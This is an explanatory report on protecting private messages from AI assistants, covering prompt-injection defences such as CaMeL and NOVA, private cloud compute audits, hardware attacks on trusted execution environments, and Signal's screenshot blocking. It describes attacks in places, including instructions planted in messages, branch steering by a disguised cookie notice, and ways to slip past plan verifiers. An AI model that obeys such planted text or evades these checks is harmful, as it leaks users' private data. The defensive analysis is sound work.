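*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, calendars and similar tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks. The design does not need a better model, but somebody has to write its policies. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

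The fixed plan is the larger restriction. If Ana writes "could you sort out the things on this list?" and Ben asks his assistant to do what she needs, the planning model can't write the steps because they are in a message it isn't allowed to read. The assistant has to give up, ask Ben to spell out the steps, or let untrusted text influence the plan.

### When the assistant works through the screen

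CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally uses the display after each click to choose its next step, so its planner is exposed to any instructions planted there. Without access to the display, the planner cannot determine whether a click opened the calendar or a notice is covering the button.

Foerster and colleagues found a way round this, which they call NOVA (Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action). The planner writes the whole plan before the agent starts, with branches for the situations that might arise. A quarantined model describes the screen, and another checks that description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a login page is open. The answer is only "yes" or "no", and the interpreter uses it to choose the next branch without sending the planner anything from the screen.

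These plans were much longer than those for email and calendar tools. They averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for plans in AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

An unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can check automatically. With isolation, the agent completed 62 of those 109 if it could make five plans and somebody picked the successful one. With a single plan, it completed 31, or 28%. Ben would normally ask only once, so for him the loss is nearly three quarters.

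Better planning models should narrow the gap. Agents with very different screen-reading models performed almost equally well on the same tasks, while changing the planner made much more difference. All the planners in the study are now old, so current ones would probably do better, but Foerster and colleagues have not measured how much. The defence needs modestly more computing, with the protected agent using about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. Fides, a related Microsoft design that returns to the planner after every step without showing it the untrusted content, used 29.6 times as many.

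With this method, text on the screen cannot add a new action. However, the method doesn't prevent what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which something on the screen deceives the model reading it and the agent takes a wrong but permitted branch. In their demonstration, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to a website of the attacker's choice. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and getting a second opinion from an independent model, but attacks got past both.

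CaMeL's policies on data would help less here than in the dinner example. A tool for creating a calendar entry has a clear purpose, so a policy can restrict who may see the entry. But a click at a certain point on the display could save an entry, delete a file or send a message, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such policies out. A screenshot also mixes Ana's words with the stranger's in one image, so software that records only that the text came from the screen cannot determine which sender to trust.

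An assistant that reads the screen but acts through well-defined tools, such as one for the calendar, would therefore be easier to secure than one that presses buttons. Developers would have to build those tools into their apps, as Apple already asks them to do for Siri. The split also benefits privacy. Foerster and colleagues suggest running the reading model on the user's device while a more powerful model elsewhere makes the plan. The company would then receive Ben's request but would not need to receive Ana's message.

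### Plans that can change

Other designs from 2026 aim to restore the flexibility lost with a fixed plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that strict isolation may keep agents from finishing tasks in a changing environment. It proposes letting the agent update its plan and security policy as it works, with an approver, typically another AI model, overseeing the changes. In DRIFT, a defence discussed in the same paper, the first plan also depends only on the user's request. One model then decides whether to change the plan, and another removes text that looks malicious.

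*PlanGuard* (2026) keeps an isolated planner but uses it to check an ordinary agent. The planner works out from the user's request which actions to expect, and a verifier compares the agent's actions with them. If Ben asked for a calendar entry, an attempt to send a message wouldn't match. The extra models add delay and expense, which *PlanGuard* proposes to reduce by training smaller ones.

An attacker might try to mislead the verifier by hiding instructions in the details of an action. According to *PlanGuard*, this would be difficult, partly because a field for a date or an amount rejects other text. This argument is convincing for dates but less so for the body of a message, which can contain any text.

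These designs can do more than CaMeL, but their security again depends partly on a model judging untrusted material correctly. In CaMeL, a stranger's message cannot change the plan, whatever it contains. If a model decides when the plan may change, attackers can try to mislead it, and developers must again measure how often they succeed. A fixed plan is enough for the dinner, but for "do what Ana needs", a plan that can change with Ben's approval may be the only workable option.

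### Can the problem be eliminated?

Neither the companies nor the NCSC expects a complete fix soon. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and bases its rule on the assumption that nobody can yet reliably detect it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon and, according to The Decoder, that it might never be fully solved. Anthropic's figures have improved greatly since then, but the company still describes prevention as one of its highest priorities and keeps adding safeguards around the model.

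David C attributes the pessimism of the NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in language models. Training, labels and filters only try to impose one from outside. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

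He advises concentrating on safeguards that don't depend on a model, and recommends CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the subject. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, once Ben's assistant had read the stranger's message, it could do only what Ben would let the stranger do.

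A company may never be able to guarantee that its model will ignore a stranger's message, but with CaMeL it can guarantee that the message will not add a step to the plan. Most assistants in use today have no published guarantee of that kind, and their users depend on success rates that the companies measure themselves. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, when websites spread faster than the safeguards and a decade of data leaks followed before better defaults made the attack rare.

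## Does processing in a private cloud solve the problem?

CaMeL limits what a misled assistant can do with Ana's message, but it does not stop a company from reading the message if the model runs on the company's servers. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a private cloud, a group of servers designed to process requests without letting even the company's own staff read them. If Ben asks for a summary of a long chat, the readable text should exist only on the phones of the people in the chat and, briefly, inside one of these servers.

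### Why requests leave the phone

A phone can run small AI models by itself, but the largest ones need more memory and processing power than it has. Companies therefore run some tasks on the device and send others to their servers, and it is hard to guess which go where. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofread and rewrote text on the device but sent requests for summaries, tables and email replies to Apple's servers.

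Private cloud servers normally need readable text because an AI model has to compute with the messages it processes. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, end-to-end encryption keeps messages private partly by preventing the service from computing anything with them.

Cryptographers have ways around this. With fully homomorphic encryption, Ben's phone could send ciphertext, the server could run the model on it, and only the phone could decrypt the answer. NYU DeTaIL Lab's *AI Assistants* says this method is as confidential as end-to-end encryption but far from practical for AI models. Another method splits the computation among several companies, none of which can see the text unless they collude. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group, says such techniques can handle small jobs like making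 a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

The server has to see the text, and with an ordinary cloud service the user has to trust the operator's promise that nobody keeps it. Apple points out that operators can break this promise by accident. A software update may add a log that records requests, or an administrator repairing an outage may copy user data.

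### How a phone checks a server

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data processed there. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* attributes the appeal of TEEs to a separation of roles, in which one company, such as Microsoft, runs the chip and the processor's maker secures it. The separation disappears when the same company does both, as Apple does in its own data centres and Google does with its AI chips.

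Isolation protects Ben only if his phone can distinguish a real TEE from an ordinary computer impersonating one. It does this through attestation. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Ben's phone checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with those of approved software, and sends nothing if there is no match.

The company could still approve a version that copies messages. To make this hard to hide, it can publish the fingerprints in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A version that copied messages would then have to appear in the log, where outside experts could look for it.

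The last element is anonymous routing, in which a relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address from the encrypted request before passing it on. The relay cannot read the request, and the server that reads it does not receive the address. This mainly protects against an attacker who has taken over one server and is waiting for a particular person's request. It cannot remove names from the text itself, and a group chat usually contains many.

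### One request through Apple's system

Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. Suppose Ben selects a long message from Ana and asks for a summary. Apple's documentation and Dittmar and colleagues' analysis describe the following sequence.

1. Ben's phone has already shown an Apple identity service that it may use PCC, and received a long-lived token in return. Apple signs this token without seeing it, so it cannot later connect the token with Ben. Through the relay, the phone exchanges the token for a batch of one-time tokens.
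2. Software on the phone decides that the on-device model can't do the job. It prepares a request with Ana's message and the name of the cloud model.
3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work, suggests a small group of servers, called nodes, without knowing who is asking. The phone accepts only nodes with a valid certificate whose attested software appears in the public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. The long-lived token goes inside the encrypted part and a one-time token goes outside.
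5. The relay forwards the request without Ben's address, and Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. Neither can read the message.
6. A node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the summary. It then deletes the request.

Apple built the nodes without the tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely or inspect a running program. Only preset measurements can leave a node. Each restart replaces the node's disk encryption keys, making any data left on the disk unreadable. The phone encrypts each request for only a few nodes, so an attacker who controlled one node could read only a small share of all requests.

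Apple promises to release the software itself within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant updates are out, so researchers may be examining a version that has handled requests for weeks. Publication makes cheating risky for Apple, but may not reveal it in time to protect Ana's message.

PCC ran entirely on Apple's servers until this year. In June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks would run on Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple says it still controls the software and that its devices trust only software it has approved. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer preview. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that since July, iPhones have shown a message asking for permission before data goes to Google's servers.

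### What outsiders found in Apple's system

Dittmar and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany, checked whether Apple's devices do what the documentation describes. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the finished programs from it to compare with the ones on Apple's devices. The team therefore reverse-engineered the software on a Mac with its protections switched off, and confirmed the results on an iPhone that Apple supplies to researchers.

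The devices followed the PCC protocol, but a background program chose between the phone and the cloud without telling the user. Dittmar and colleagues add that once a user turns on Apple's AI, all their emails go to PCC for summaries. This seems too strong, because their own list of functions shows Mail's automatic previews running on the device.

Next they altered the tokens to see which checks Apple's servers made. The servers rejected an expired one-time token and a blank long-lived token. But the servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times, and accepted long-lived tokens with a blank signature. They also accepted one-time tokens from one Mac with a long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together.

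These gaps mostly concern who may use Apple's servers, not who can read Ana's message. An attacker with a forged signature would still need a valid one-time token. The researchers expect the missing check to matter mainly if Apple later relies on the long-lived token to block abuse. Phones do not normally reuse one-time tokens, and the team had to restore a spent one from a backup to do so.

One finding that does affect privacy is that each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the long-lived token, and so reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the danger by giving all the pieces needed for linking only to the node that processes the request. An attacker would have to break into that node, where they could read the request anyway. Linking would still give them more information, because a second request might contain the name missing from the first.

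Dittmar and colleagues reported all this to Apple before submitting the paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

They also confirmed that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with servers that keep nothing but does not prove it, because a server that secretly copied requests without using them would pass the same test. The team worked with macOS 15.5 and iOS 26.2, so their results predate iOS 27, the new Siri, the move to Google Cloud and the permission message about Google's servers.

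Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more serious flaw that came to light in July. Drinor, a researcher at the security company, found that an attacker could write files with full administrator rights while a PCC node was starting up. He used the flaw to redirect a node's internal measurements to his own server. Apple paid him $150,000.

Drinor found the flaw in a copy of the node software that Apple lets researchers run on their own machines, so he did not need access to a server handling real requests. This is a good argument for publishing the software. The flaw also shows the limit of attestation, which proves that a server is running the listed software but not that the software is free of mistakes. An auditor hired by Apple has examined the company's controls over how it sets up PCC servers, but a review of controls is not a search for bugs in the code.

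### The audit of WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp's private cloud, which Meta calls Private Processing, runs AI features inside the messaging app, such as summaries of unread messages. It does not read the screen, but it raises the same problem as a screen-reading assistant because the app sends decrypted messages to a server. The public audit of Private Processing is unusually detailed.

The phone encrypts each request with a temporary key that Meta cannot access, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The model then runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware in a confidential virtual machine, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), without storing the messages.

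Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the system before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, which the company published in April 2026, reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The table covers the four that the auditors discuss in most detail.

| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint | As an insider at Meta, run malicious code that attestation would not reveal | Strict checks on those settings |
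| The fingerprint left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | Read messages or keys from protected memory | Startup software that verifies the tables |
| WhatsApp believed the firmware's own statement of which security updates it had | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as up to date | A comparison with a certificate signed by AMD |
| Attestation reports contained nothing to prove they were new | Break into one TEE, then reuse its report to impersonate the service | A fresh random value from the phone in every report |

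In all four cases, a user's phone could have accepted the server as genuine while somebody else read the messages. Users therefore learn little from a company's claim that it uses attestation. They also need to know which parts of the machine the fingerprint covers and whether the phone can detect an old report.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four before the launch. It left the remaining eight, all minor, unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The auditors still could not call the system fully checkable, because outsiders have trouble rebuilding the server software to compare it with what Meta runs.

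The auditors blame the way Meta built and deployed the system, not the idea of a TEE, and they think private AI functions are possible with enough care. They also expect other companies to repeat these mistakes, which is a reason to audit every private cloud the same way.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. It handles some functions on Pixel phones, where users can find its requests in a network log. If Ben shares his screen in an ordinary Gemini chat, however, the retention rules for chats apply. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists the system's protections, including third-party relays, anonymous tokens and a ban on remote logins to the TPUs.

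Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the system between April and September 2025. They did not review the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that part of the system runs on. Their most notable privacy finding was that an attacker could sometimes use a request's timing to work out who had sent it, though they rated this as hard to exploit. Google replied that the traffic from the system's many simultaneous users hides any single user. Google also said it was working on other weaknesses that could let an attacker overload parts of the service.

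Google's design also has a weakness that a patch can't fix. An iPhone checks the attestation of Apple's nodes itself, but in the design NCC Group reviewed, a phone relied on a public key built into its software, and a central Google system called Borg Prime checked the servers' attestation. If Google made Borg Prime approve a modified server, that server could copy user data.

Anderson and colleagues accept this because any company that designs the hardware could build in a hidden way to extract the data. They think Google has limited the risk well, so that the data could be exposed only if Google decided to do it as an organisation, and they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that it had omitted. Ben is therefore well protected from a dishonest employee, but much less so from Google itself.

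Google publishes fingerprints of its server software and told NCC Group that it would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google calls the outside audit a "foundational step" towards deeper checks.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory that would persist on the servers and protect user data across devices. It was still a plan in September, according to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). An intruder on a server that deletes every request could see only what it is processing at that moment. A lasting memory, which could include Ana's message, would need strong protection for as long as it exists.

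### Attacks on the hardware

Physical attacks are a particular concern in a private cloud because the hardware has to keep out the operator, among others, and the operator has the machines in its own buildings.

In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a $1,000 device attached to a server's memory to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* also describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that needed no such device. The TDXRay researchers watched how a program used the processor's cache, its short-term memory, and reconstructed users' prompts word for word, although the main memory was encrypted. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, also cites Battering RAM, an attack that reads supposedly encrypted memory with cheap hardware.

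The most worrying of these results is the theft of an attestation key. An attacker with the key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE, and phones would send that computer requests it could read.

Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to add its own controls over which processors to trust. Apple's threat model includes attackers with physical access. Apple takes detailed images of the parts of each PCC server, seals the machine with a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks. It accepts that a skilled attacker might still break into a few machines, and relies on anonymous routing to keep the attacker from choosing whose requests those machines receive.

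The move to Google Cloud makes this defence more important, because PCC now also uses TDX, the Intel technology that both TEE.fail and TDXRay attacked. Apple says it does not depend on such technology alone. It keeps a ledger of every machine that nobody can alter unnoticed, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. An attacker should therefore need more than a stolen Intel key, if the design works as Apple describes.

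### Is this still end-to-end encryption?

Knodel and colleagues, at New York University and Cornell, first posted their paper on AI and end-to-end encryption in December 2024, before WhatsApp or Google had announced a private cloud. They ask whether an AI model can process encrypted messages without breaking the promise that encryption makes. They answer that it may, under conditions:

- **Training:** companies should not use the messages to train AI models that other people share.
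- **Processing:** the device itself should do the work where possible. Otherwise, no third party may be able to see or use the messages without breaking encryption, and the messages may serve only the user's own requests.
- **Disclosure:** a messaging provider should not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
- **Consent:** AI functions should generally be off until the user chooses them. The provider also has to consider how the other people in a group can consent.

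PCC and Private Processing nearly meet the requirements on training and use, at least on paper, since both companies say they keep no messages. The requirement that no third party can see the content is harder to judge. The operator sees nothing while the TEE is secure, but anyone who breaks the TEE can read Ana's message without breaking the encryption that protected it in transit. Apple fails more clearly on consent, because users who don't know whether a summary is made on the phone or in the cloud can't make a real choice between them.

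Critics doubt that TEEs can protect data from the company that runs them. The ACLU argues that the point of end-to-end encryption is that users don't have to trust the service. Meta is vulnerable to political pressure, legal orders and hackers, and it has physical access to its servers. If Meta chose to cheat or was forced to, it could probably read what WhatsApp sends to its AI.

The ACLU also doubts that outsiders can supervise the system. Meta offers researchers finished programs and some of the source code, and WhatsApp users have to generate a report before they can see a log of attestations. Part of the software is a language model, which is hard to audit even with full access, and the ACLU asks who would pay for the audits. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a short note on the ACLU article, describes the promises of confidential cloud computing as resting on "shaky foundations"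 and recommends local processing as the minimum.

WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI functions. The ACLU takes the setting as an implicit admission that those functions leak data. This argument is weaker than its others, because Meta could equally have added the setting for people who simply do not want an AI in the conversation.

In September 2026, EFF's Portnoy and Klosowski reached a similar conclusion in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They are less concerned about AI that runs on the device than about AI that runs on servers. Whittaker calls confidential computing "not a complete solution", because the companies that run it still decide how much privacy users get.

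Meta makes a much bolder claim for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its chatbot that it announced in May. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* quotes the company as promising that "no one - not even Meta - can read your conversations". The audit and the physical attacks show that this promise is too absolute. Incognito Chat is still a large change from ordinary chats with Meta AI, which reach the company's servers in readable form, as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) points out.

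Another essay, *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, describes the service as a new standard for confidential AI, although its transparency is "still partial". The essay approves of what Meta gives up. Because the company cannot read the chats, it will find it harder to personalise advertising, and its staff cannot review conversations for abuse. The lack of abuse review is a real drawback, since some of those conversations will be harmful.

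The two sides mostly compare the private cloud with different things. It removes employees, most hackers and stored records from the dangers facing someone who already pastes messages into an ordinary chatbot. But someone whose messages have never left the phones of the people in the chat would start to depend on a company, its chip suppliers and a great deal of software working correctly. Even *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which argues for private clouds and says they can keep queries out of reach of a subpoena, concedes that users cannot fully verify any of them today and that end-to-end encryption protects against stronger adversaries.

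The subpoena argument holds for past requests, because a company cannot hand over data it has not kept. It does not cover an order to change the software, and the ACLU's worry about legal compulsion applies mainly to such orders.

More companies are adopting the approach. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, and that Anthropic has published a paper on it. Miller also reports that the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to such providers, then disconnected three of them, and one was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. A case involving one small provider is little evidence about Apple or Google, and the leak may have happened outside the TEE.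 Still, users of a service that advertises a TEE have reason to ask what happens to their prompts before they reach it.

### What a TEE cannot address

Even a perfect TEE would not protect Ana from prompt injection. A stranger's message in the group chat could mislead the model into leaking the data through the assistant on Ben's phone. The attestation would still be valid, because the server would be running exactly the software in the public log.

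A TEE also doesn't limit how much the phone uploads. Apple promises to use the data only for Ben's request, but software on the phone determines what the request contains. If Ben asks when Ana's appointment is, his assistant could send one line or six months of conversation, and the private cloud would protect both equally.

The TEE also doesn't protect data after it leaves, such as a summary in Ben's saved Siri conversations or a search query that an assistant sends to a restaurant-booking service.

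## What can apps and users block?

The surest way to keep Ana's message out of an assistant's uploads, logs and memory is to stop the assistant from reading it. A messaging app's developer can try hiding the app's window from screen capture, and Ben can try changing the settings on his phone or computer. Signal has tried hiding its window on Windows, iOS, Android and macOS, with a different result on each.

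### How Signal blanked its window on Windows

In May 2025 Signal added a setting called Screen security to its Windows app to keep the app's window out of Recall's snapshots. Microsoft had redesigned Recall by then, but Recall still captured any open chat, and Microsoft had given developers of messaging apps no setting to prevent this.

As a workaround, Signal uses the copy protection that Windows offers for films. When a video app marks its window as protected, screenshots show an empty space in place of the film. Microsoft told developers that content in a window marked this way "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". Signal marks its own window this way by default on Windows 11.

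The mark also blanks screenshots that Ben takes himself, perhaps to save an address Ana has sent. Signal warned that screen readers and magnifiers might not work correctly with it. Users can turn the setting off in the privacy menu, but they have to confirm after seeing a warning, so they are unlikely to do it by accident.

Signal also pointed out that Recall already skipped private browser windows, and argued that messages deserved at least as much care. In July 2025, the browser Brave used that exception by reporting every tab to Windows as private, which blocked Recall but not ordinary screenshots. The loss of screenshots in Signal therefore seems to come from what Microsoft offers messaging apps, not from any technical need. The same month, AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added an option to its Windows program that turns Recall off.

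### The 2026 measures on phones

On 20 November 2026 Signal announced similar protection against the assistants built into phones. On iOS 27 its Block Siri AI setting, which is on by default, blocks screenshots inside the app and in the App Switcher, the row of thumbnails that appears when a user changes apps. The setting also blocks screen recordings, and a user who needs a screenshot can pause it for ten minutes, according to Levytam's *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (2026).

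*Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a screenshot taken in Signal showed the app's logo on a white background instead of messages. This confirms that the block works on ordinary screenshots, but it is only indirect evidence about Siri, because Pogorelec does not report asking it what was on the screen.

On Android, by contrast, Signal allows screenshots by default, because on many phones it could not reliably detect a blocked screenshot and tell Ben why it had failed. When Signal detects an AI assistant trying to read its screen, it turns on Screen security, which blocks all screenshots of the app until Ben turns the setting off.

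Ben sees a prompt about the change and can reverse it there. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, which draws on the app's published source code, reports that the prompt then does not reappear for 90 days. Users can also turn on the same setting themselves before an assistant appears.

The Android design doesn't inconvenience people who never open an assistant over a chat, but it works only if Signal recognises the assistant. An agent that reads the window through the accessibility interface might not trigger it. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls the change a useful new barrier and tells readers they only need to update the app. This advice is sounder for iPhones, where the block is on by default, than for Android.

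### Why Macs are different, and what else stays open

Signal has no equivalent for Macs. Whittaker says this is because Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers no easy way to restrict AI access without drastically damaging the experience of using an app. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*, the more specific obstacle is that Signal found no macOS function that reliably prevents screenshots. macOS protects windows only against continuous recording, but most agents take single screenshots.

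Signal advises people with macOS 27 to add the Signal app to Apple's list of apps that Siri may not read. This is sensible, but the list applies only to Apple's own software, so it would not stop Gemini, which can now operate apps on Macs too. If Ben uses Signal on both an iPhone and a Mac, his iPhone hides Ana's message from screenshots, but his Mac does not.

Whittaker calls the block incomplete even on phones, because it covers only screen captures, not stored files. Notifications also remain exposed, though Signal users can hide the sender's name and the message in them.

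Agents from other companies are a further problem. Signal's announcement followed reports that Meta's Muse had been able to read Signal messages (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting*). Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, says Muse broke into Signal conversations. That wording may mislead, because Whittaker's complaint is about permissions that people grant Muse during setup. She wants tools that would let apps refuse such agents, and does not suggest that blocking screenshots is enough.

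Signal's last resort would be to stop supporting an operating system. It wrote in 2025 that it would have to do this if the system were no longer a suitable foundation for private messaging. Ben would then lose the app and might move his conversations to a less private one.

### What iPhone users can exclude

On 26 October 2026, Apple released iOS 27.2 with a setting called Excluded Apps, which lets users choose apps that Siri, Search and suggestions may not read. It is under Siri in the phone's settings. iPads and Macs with macOS 27 have the same setting.

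Before this, users had to look for controls in several places. One switch stopped Siri from learning from a particular app (Adorno, 2026, *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*). Another kept an app's content out of search. Neither stopped Siri from reading the app's window when the user asked about the screen, so the only way to block that completely was to turn Siri AI off. Users can still do that and return to the older Siri, at least for now.

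Excluded Apps also covers what an app shows on screen. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), which relays EFF's tests, a user who excludes Signal can no longer ask Siri about anything on Signal's screen. Excluding Apple's Messages app also stops Siri from reading messages aloud or replying to them. EFF takes these lost features as a sign that the setting works.

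They are a good sign, but they show only that Siri stops answering questions about the app. Apple does not explain in its release notes what else Siri can still do with an excluded app. To find out, testers would have to search every index and cache on the phone for traces of the app's messages. Still, a single list that people can find and understand is a large improvement on scattered switches.

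The same update also let Siri use photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemails and Safari browsing history, and recall past conversations. A user who installed 27.2 without excluding any apps therefore gave Siri access to more data than before. Excluding an app doesn't protect copies of its content elsewhere, such as a message from Ana that Ben has pasted into his notes.

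### What Android users can turn off

Google splits the equivalent controls between two places. In the Gemini app's Connected Apps menu, users choose which apps Gemini may use directly. EFF likes that people have to opt in but finds the menu not very intuitive. Signal does not support this kind of connection, so Gemini cannot get Signal messages that way.

The same menu contains Device Assistance, which lets Gemini read notifications. EFF thinks most people have it on, because Gemini also needs it for simple tasks such as setting a timer. Ben therefore cannot stop Gemini from reading his notifications without also losing the ability to set timers with it, and he cannot make an exception for one app.

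The second control is screen context, Gemini's automatic reading of the display. Its switches for text and screenshots apply to every app on the phone. Turning them off stops only the automatic reading, so a user can still deliberately share the screen with the "Ask about…" button.

| Control | Who sets it | On by default? | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on Windows 11 | Signal; the user can turn it off | Yes | Recall and all other screenshots of Signal | Files; other people's devices |
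| Signal on iOS 27 | Signal; the user can turn it off or pause it | Yes | Screenshots and recordings of Signal | Files; other people's devices |
| Signal on Android | Signal, when it detects an assistant; the user can turn it on earlier or off | Only after detection | Screenshots of Signal | Files; notifications; assistants it does not detect |
| Brave on Windows | Brave | Yes | Recall's snapshots of the browser | Other apps; other ways of capturing the screen |
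| Apple's Excluded Apps | The user | No, the user adds each app | Siri's access to the app, including its window | Other companies' agents; copies outside the app |
| Gemini's Connected Apps | The user | Apps are off until the user connects them | Gemini's direct use of an app | Screen reading; notifications, if Device Assistance is on |
| Gemini's screen context | The user | Google does not say | Automatic reading of the screen, in all apps at once | "Ask about…"; notifications |

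### What blocking costs

People take screenshots of chats for good reasons. Someone who receives threats may need a record for the police, and Ben may want to keep the directions to Ana's house. On an iPhone, a ten-minute pause handles most of these cases if the user remembers to use it before the message disappears.

Blocking can cause much more serious problems for disabled users. If Signal's block on Windows interferes with a magnifier, the user has to turn the block off to read a message, which also lets Recall capture the chat. The people they write to then lose protection too, through no fault of anyone in the conversation. A blind person might also want Siri to describe a photograph from a friend, in which case the assistant is itself the accessibility tool.

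People are less likely to keep a protection on if it disables features they use. If excluding Messages means losing spoken replies in the car, some drivers will take it off the exclusion list and forget to put it back. Fewer people would turn off a control that let an assistant read a message aloud but stopped it from storing the message.

These settings work only on the device where they are turned on. Ana can use every control in the table, and Ben's Mac will still show her message to whatever agent he has installed. In a group, one such device is enough to expose the messages. When Signal turns on its block by default, it does so on Ben's phone as well as Ana's, so she benefits without Ben having to do anything. Excluded Apps, however, protects her only if Ben knows about it and adds the app.

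### What Signal and the campaigners want

Signal has made two requests to Apple, Google and Microsoft. The first is for an easy, documented way for developers to opt an app out of AI access. It would cover screen reading, files, notifications and the other channels the system uses to share data, without disrupting the app's normal functions. It would replace a mark that blocks all capture of a window with one that only stops AI from reading the app, so Ben could take a screenshot and a blind user could keep using her magnifier.

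The second request is for better documentation of how the companies' agents obtain and process data. Without it, Signal has had to investigate the systems from the outside and cannot know whether it has blocked every route to the data. Whittaker does not accept confidential computing, the technique behind private clouds, as a substitute, because providers would still decide how much privacy users get.

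EFF has focused on controls for users. Klosowski (2026) writes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that EFF's Encrypt It Already campaign asked for a simple way to keep the system's AI out of an app, even if that meant losing some features. He says Excluded Apps meets that demand. EFF now wants Google to let people turn off notification reading and screen context for individual apps, and wants Apple to offer a mode that uses only on-device AI, like one Samsung has offered.

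An on-device mode would keep Ana's message off company servers, but Signal warned in its 2025 post that a local model with enough permissions could scan someone's documents and build a detailed profile for advertisers. The mode would also need limits on what the model may read and keep.

Fight for the Future, a US digital-rights group, goes further. In an open letter, Fight for the Future's *AI Snitches*, it addresses Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and sets out several possible standards:

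- **Human Only Mode:** one click turns off every AI agent on the device, and agents cannot go back later to review what happened while they were off.
- **Private Mode:** any participant can ban agents from a private conversation, and the ban is the default for private chats.
- **A developer ban:** an app's developer can block agents in a way that users can't override.
- **Consent from everyone:** an agent needs the agreement of all the people in a chat before it sends the chat's data to a server.

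The letter also asks that agents identify themselves in chats, that users approve each app an agent may enter, and that anyone affected by an agent can find out what data it is using and why.

Human Only Mode also bars agents from reviewing the session later. Without this rule, turning an agent off for an hour would achieve little, because the agent could read that hour's messages in the app's history afterwards. To enforce the rule, operating systems would have to either record which messages arrived during the session or block agents from the app's whole history. Blocking the whole history is probably easier to build.

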